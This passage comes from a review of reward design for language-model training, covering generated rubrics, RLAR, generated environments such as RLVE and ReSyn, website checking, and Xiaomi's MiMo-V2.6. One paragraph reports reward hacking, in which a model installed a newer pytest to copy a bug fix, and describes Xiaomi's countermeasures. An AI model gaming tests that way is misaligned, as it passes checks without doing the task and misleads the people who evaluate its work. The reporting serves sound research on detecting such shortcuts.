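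The rubrics still worked well on average. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, and tested it on 1,000 others. The judge gave each answer a single rating, with or without a rubric to guide it. The table shows the trained models' scores.

| Reward | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
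|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Judge's rating, guided by a generated rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Training with human-written rubrics gave 34.8%, so the generated rubrics were about as good, provided that the model writing them could see a reference answer. The 1.1-point difference could easily be noise, since what appears to be the same setup scored 37.2% in another of the paper's experiments. Much of the remaining expert work is therefore in the reference answers, although stronger language models generated some of them.

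The weights mattered much less than they do in robot rewards. Removing the labels that mark criteria as essential or optional raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no criterion can't grow out of proportion to the others the way the speed term did in Eureka's humanoid reward.

Training on the science rubrics also improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by 7% compared with training on the judge's rating alone. The researchers chose the training questions to match that test's subjects, so this is transfer to a new format but not to a new domain.

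### RLAR: an agent that collects rewards

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, try to avoid choosing one kind of reward for every question. Their system starts with a general-purpose reward model and adds to its collection as training goes on. For each question, an agent based on GPT-5 sees the question, the model's answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the collection already contains a suitable reward. If it doesn't, the agent has two ways to add one:

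- **Find a reward model.** The agent searches Hugging Face, a public library of models, for a reward model with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. It filters and ranks the results, downloads the best match and writes the code to run it.
- **Write a checking program.** The agent lists up to five ways to score the task, such as comparing final numbers or running test cases, and writes the best one in Python.

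Feng and colleagues trained two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on a mixture of mathematics, coding, translation and dialogue. The table shows average scores on nine tests.

| Reward used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| Best single ready-made reward model | 34.1 | 39.1 |
| Rewards designed by people for each domain | 33.6 | 44.4 |
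| GPT-5 as the judge of every answer | 39.9 | 45.9 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 47.2 |

RLAR's reported gains of 10% to 60% are relative to the models before training (10.4% for Llama and 61.9% for Qwen). RLAR beat GPT-5 as a judge by less than two points for both models, though it used about a fifth of the tokens and a quarter of the GPU time.

Two mathematics tests account for 63% of Qwen's gain. On one, the school-level GSM8K, its score rose from 32.0 to 93.7. Much of that rise probably came from learning the answer format. GSM8K requires the final answer after a certain marker, while the other test requires it in a box. With three of the ready-made reward models, Qwen learned to use the box everywhere and scored zero on GSM8K. On the remaining tests, RLAR raised Qwen's average from 30.0 to 38.7, a gain of 29%.

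Llama gained in mathematics and coding, but its dialogue score fell from 69.0 to 67.0. With the human-designed rewards, its GSM8K score fell from 60.5 to 42.4, even though those rewards were given for correct final answers in mathematics. That suggests individual training runs can go badly wrong, so small differences between methods don't mean much.

Four of the nine tests had no questions in the training data. On the 60 problems from two AIME competitions, Llama went from two correct answers to six and Qwen from one to ten. Both models also improved on MBPP, a programming test, but some of the other rewards improved them more. These results show that the gains carry over to new tests of mathematics, coding and translation, but not that they transfer to new domains, because the models had trained in all three.

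The agent wrote 118 scoring programs, of which 112 ran. The researchers counted a program as running if it returned a number for one made-up example, which is weak evidence that its reward is right. The agent also found 21 candidate reward models and got 10 of them working.

The programs did little of the scoring in the appendix's analysis, where 96.4% of calls went to learned reward models and more than half of all calls went to a single model. The training data described in the appendix included only one mathematics set and no coding, so the programs may have done more of the scoring in the main experiment, where removing them clearly lowered the mathematics and coding scores.

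For essay writing and filling gaps in essays, RLAR's agent found no specialized reward model in more than 40% of cases and used the default instead. RLAR can reuse reward models that other people have trained, but it can't make up for a missing one.

A separate experiment tested whether an agent can choose well from a large collection of reward models. For each of 400 questions, the agent had to pick, from 50 existing models, one that would prefer the best of four answers. The agent's picks were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best single model. A perfect selector would have reached 93.5%. A collection of reward models with a good selector may therefore be a more practical route to meaning (c) than one model for everything, provided that the collection covers the task.

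### Generating the problems as well

Training a language model with rewards requires questions as well as a way to check the answers. For some kinds of problem, a program can generate both. In a sorting environment, for example, a program makes a random list of numbers, the model has to sort it without running code, and its answer is compared with the output of a sorting program. Longer lists make the task harder. Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. A program can check a finished Sudoku with a few rules, even if it can't solve one.

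Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 such environments by hand for *RLVE*. During training, each environment's problems get harder whenever the model solves 90% of the hardest current ones, so that GRPO keeps getting groups with both right and wrong answers.

Zeng and colleagues trained each of four models on one, four, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. All four models did better when trained on more environments, although even one environment can produce unlimited problems. They then used all 400 environments to train a small model that had stopped improving on its original data. Its average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.4 points after 1,100 GPU hours. Continuing to train it on the original data instead added only 0.5 points after 3,600 GPU hours.

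Zeng and colleagues also tried having language models build the environments, but found it hard to get clear questions, valid problems and robust verifiers without human help. He, Weir and colleagues (2026) got further in *ReSyn* by generating many environments and discarding the bad ones. They started with about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, write eight environments for each. The model then reviewed the code and the questions, and environments that failed could be revised once. Finally, the model tried to solve the problems, and they kept an environment only if the model's success rate fell significantly as the difficulty setting rose. This removed most problems that were trivial or impossible.

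Filtering left 418 of roughly 800 environments. Some were removed only because they were too easy or too hard, not because they were faulty. People still chose some of the keywords and removed topics that a program could not check.

He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 16,000 problems from these environments. The table shows its accuracy before and after.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
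| BBH (23 kinds of reasoning task) | 65.9% | 75.2% |
| BBEH (harder versions of those tasks) | 11.2% | 14.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.8% | 14.0% |

The mathematics results are the best evidence of transfer, because He and colleagues included no mathematics dataset in training, although the keywords included "number theory" and "math operations". The BBH result is weaker evidence, since Claude had suggested many of the keywords after seeing one problem from each BBH task. On BBEH, the reported 27% improvement brings the model only slightly above 13.1%, the score it would get by always giving each task's most common answer.

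A greater variety of environments seemed to help here too. With the total number of problems fixed, training on 400 environments gave 75.2% on BBH, compared with 69.9% for 100 environments and 71.2% for 25. The higher score for 25 environments than for 100 suggests that differences of a few points can be noise.

Letting programs supply the answers also improved accuracy on BBH, though it made no real difference on BBEH. A language model can write a program that checks answers to a problem it can't reliably solve itself. When Claude's own solutions served as the answer key, BBH accuracy reached only 68.8%.

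Combining environments may let people write fewer of them. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), training on combinations of 50 base environments worked about as well as training on 300 separate ones.

### Environments for agents

Environments for agents are harder to generate because they need working software as well as a question and an answer. To train an agent to book an appointment, a developer needs a website whose links work, a database that records the booking, and a check that the right entry appeared. *AutoGym* (2026) adds that tasks generated in a single pass often look difficult because of their complicated wording but are easy to do.

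Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, measured how often generated websites fail. A language model produced 500 websites with 6,842 tasks, covering areas such as shopping, banking and healthcare. Only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. The faults included broken links, missing buttons that the tasks required, and pages that contradicted the database.

| Checking method | Tasks possible to complete | Success rate of human testers |
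|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| Fixed rules | 53.2% | 27.2% |
| One language model as checker | 70.4% | 54.3% |
| Full checking and repair | 94.8% | 91.4% |

The full method checks each website with fixed rules and several language-model checkers, repairs the faults in order of importance and checks again, which takes 18 minutes per website. Fixed rules alone barely helped, because a site can pass every test of its links and data and still lack a step the task requires.

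The agent trained on these websites was a small network with fewer than 10 million parameters, not a language model. Its reward included a progress bonus much like potential-based shaping. On websites left out of training, it succeeded 58.7% of the time with the full method and 38.5% without the check that tasks were possible. Zhang and colleagues also report better results on three standard web benchmarks it had not been trained on.

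*Fara-1.5* (2026) trained agents on imitations of four real websites, including GitHub and Apple's, and found that their performance on the live sites improved. This resembles the step from a simulator to a real robot, but the live sites were the same ones imitated in training.

### Checking the checks at a large developer

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, trains its language models with thousands of generated environments. Before training on a coding task, Xiaomi has an agent attempt the task four times. A second agent works out what a correct solution requires, reads all four attempts and compares its judgement of each with the test results. The tests are probably too weak if a wrong solution passed, or too strict if a right one failed. A similar review corrects the rubrics for office tasks.

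Some rubrics also come from stored attempts. An agent studies several attempts at a task and writes criteria for the quality of the solution and for how the model worked. During training, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{test}} \times S_{\text{solution}} \times S_{\text{behaviour}},$$

where $R_{\text{test}}$ is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. A solution that passes and scores 0.8 and 0.9 on the two rubrics earns 0.72. One that fails earns nothing, however tidy it is, so the rubric can't make up for wrong code.

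A model can still pass the tests by reward hacking. When Xiaomi's model had to fix a bug in pytest, a tool for testing software, it installed a later version of pytest and looked for the fix there. Xiaomi had another agent search the environments for such shortcuts and closed the ones it found, repeating this until the agent found no more. Hacking still occurred in fewer than 2% of attempts during training, and Xiaomi set the reward for confirmed cases to zero.

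People still supplied much of the raw material. Employees contributed real programming requests, outside companies sold tasks to Xiaomi, and the security tasks came from a public collection of bugs that people had confirmed. During training, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Because the model was trained on programming, this gain does not measure transfer to a new domain.

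### What do hand-built environments cost?

Reliable figures for the cost of building environments are hard to find. Zeng and colleagues argue that their 400 environments were cheap, and compare them with DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems that took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to build. But DeepMath-103K is a fixed dataset, not an environment, and the comparison leaves out the cost of the "substantial human effort" that Zeng and colleagues say they put into their own environments.

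There are better figures for generated environments. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) reports using 2.27 to 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments for agents that use the command line. At ten dollars per million tokens, each environment would cost less than 30 cents, excluding designing the system and preparing the tasks it starts from. Generating a candidate environment is clearly cheap, so the total cost depends mainly on how much checking it needs and how much of that people have to do.

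### What carries over from robotics?

A rubric or verifier is easier to test before training than a robot reward. The language model can already write answers, so a developer can collect a few hundred, score them and read the ones with surprising scores. CARD runs a similar check on recorded robot attempts, but it can miss a reward that gives a higher total for hovering. That problem doesn't arise when a finished answer gets a single score instead of a running total. Checking stored answers still can't expose a shortcut the model hasn't found yet, so Xiaomi kept checking during training.

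The amount of computing also differs. Eureka may train 400 policies to find a reward for one task, while He and colleagues trained one model on 418 environments at once. The disadvantage of training on many environments together is that nobody sees what the model learns from each reward. Eureka has a task metric separate from the reward, but in a generated environment the verifier is usually both. A verifier that rejects every answer does little harm under GRPO, because all the answers get the same score. If a verifier accepts a common wrong answer, the model will learn to give that answer, and its training score will go up.

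As with DrEureka's robots, the trained policy carries over to new tasks, but the reward doesn't. A program that checks sorted lists can't score a translation, but practice at sorting and similar puzzles can make a model better at mathematics. This transfer is more useful for language models than for most robot policies, because one language model handles every task through text. But He and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues measured it only on tests with exact answers, so their results don't show whether training on checkable puzzles also improves medical advice or essays, where generated rewards are harder to trust.
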